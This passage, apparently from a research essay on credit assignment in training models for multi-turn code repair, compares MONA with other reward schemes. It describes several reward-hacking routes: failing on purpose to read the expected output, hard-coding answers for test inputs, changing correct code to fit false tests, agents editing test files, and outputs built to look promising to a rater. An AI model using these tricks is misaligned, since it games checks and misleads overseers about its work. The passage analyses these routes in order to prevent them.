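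*MURPHY* has a similar structure. Its separate updates for each group of siblings look like step-by-step training, but a failed program's reward still depends on its repairs, so the model has an incentive to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, from an overseer's own predictions to playing out the whole episode and using the resulting rewards. The last method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. *MURPHY*'s credit is close to that end of the range because it comes from repairs that the model wrote during training and the software tested.

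### How far the results apply to repair

A model trained with any of the six methods in the table couldn't use the trick from the programming experiment. The tests come from the dataset, so an early attempt can't make them easier for a later one to pass. ReVeal is a closer match because its model does write tests, and it gives those tests credit for later improvements. But its main reward depends on the dataset's tests, so writing many trivial tests wouldn't make a wrong program look correct.

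A repair loop offers one two-attempt shortcut, in which a model fails on purpose, reads the expected output in the feedback, and prints it on the next attempt. If public tests determined the reward, later-success credit would reward both the deliberate failure and the copying, while an own-result reward would reward only the copying. Models also fail by accident often enough to get the expected output without planning to. Gehring and colleagues address this by including private tests in the reward, which works whichever attempt gets the credit.

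Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In their programming task, the model could have written a program that recognizes each test's input and prints the expected output. COBALT shows that this limitation matters for repair. Its training passes no credit between attempts, yet the trained models still changed correct programs to satisfy false tests.

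Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the behavior disappears. The same model writes every attempt, so training on later turns can change how it writes the first program. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with MONA could still carry out a multi-step hack for reasons other than its reward.

The argument is stronger for coding agents. An agent may write its own tests, edit a test file or leave data on disk that a later step uses, so an early action can change how the software grades a later one. This is closer to MONA's experiment, though that experiment had only two steps and used a model from 2024. Own-result rewards are also hardest to use on these tasks, because a single edit often has no meaningful test result of its own.

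MONA may also reduce performance. Training on one step at a time can miss a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it would work. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, when they expected monitoring to catch most reward hacking. Stuhlmüller and Byun anticipated pressure to train systems end to end, since this usually improves whatever measure the developers track. Liu and colleagues found that first attempts at writing kernels got worse when later scores no longer counted.

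One-step recoverability suggests when leaving out approval, as COBALT does, would do little harm. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy. A perfect model could repair any failed program on the next attempt, so as long as attempts remain, every failure would deserve the same approval. Leaving approval out would then make no difference when comparing one failure with another. For a real model, approval could reflect how easy each failure is to repair.

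This suggests another way to reward useful failures. Before the model writes a repair, a person or a separate model could read the failed program and its feedback, then rate how good a starting point the program is. The rating would judge the approach as well as the test results, so it would be closer to process supervision than the rewards in the table. It wouldn't credit an attempt for later scores, but it would encourage the model to write failed programs that look promising to the rater, whether or not they are easy to fix.
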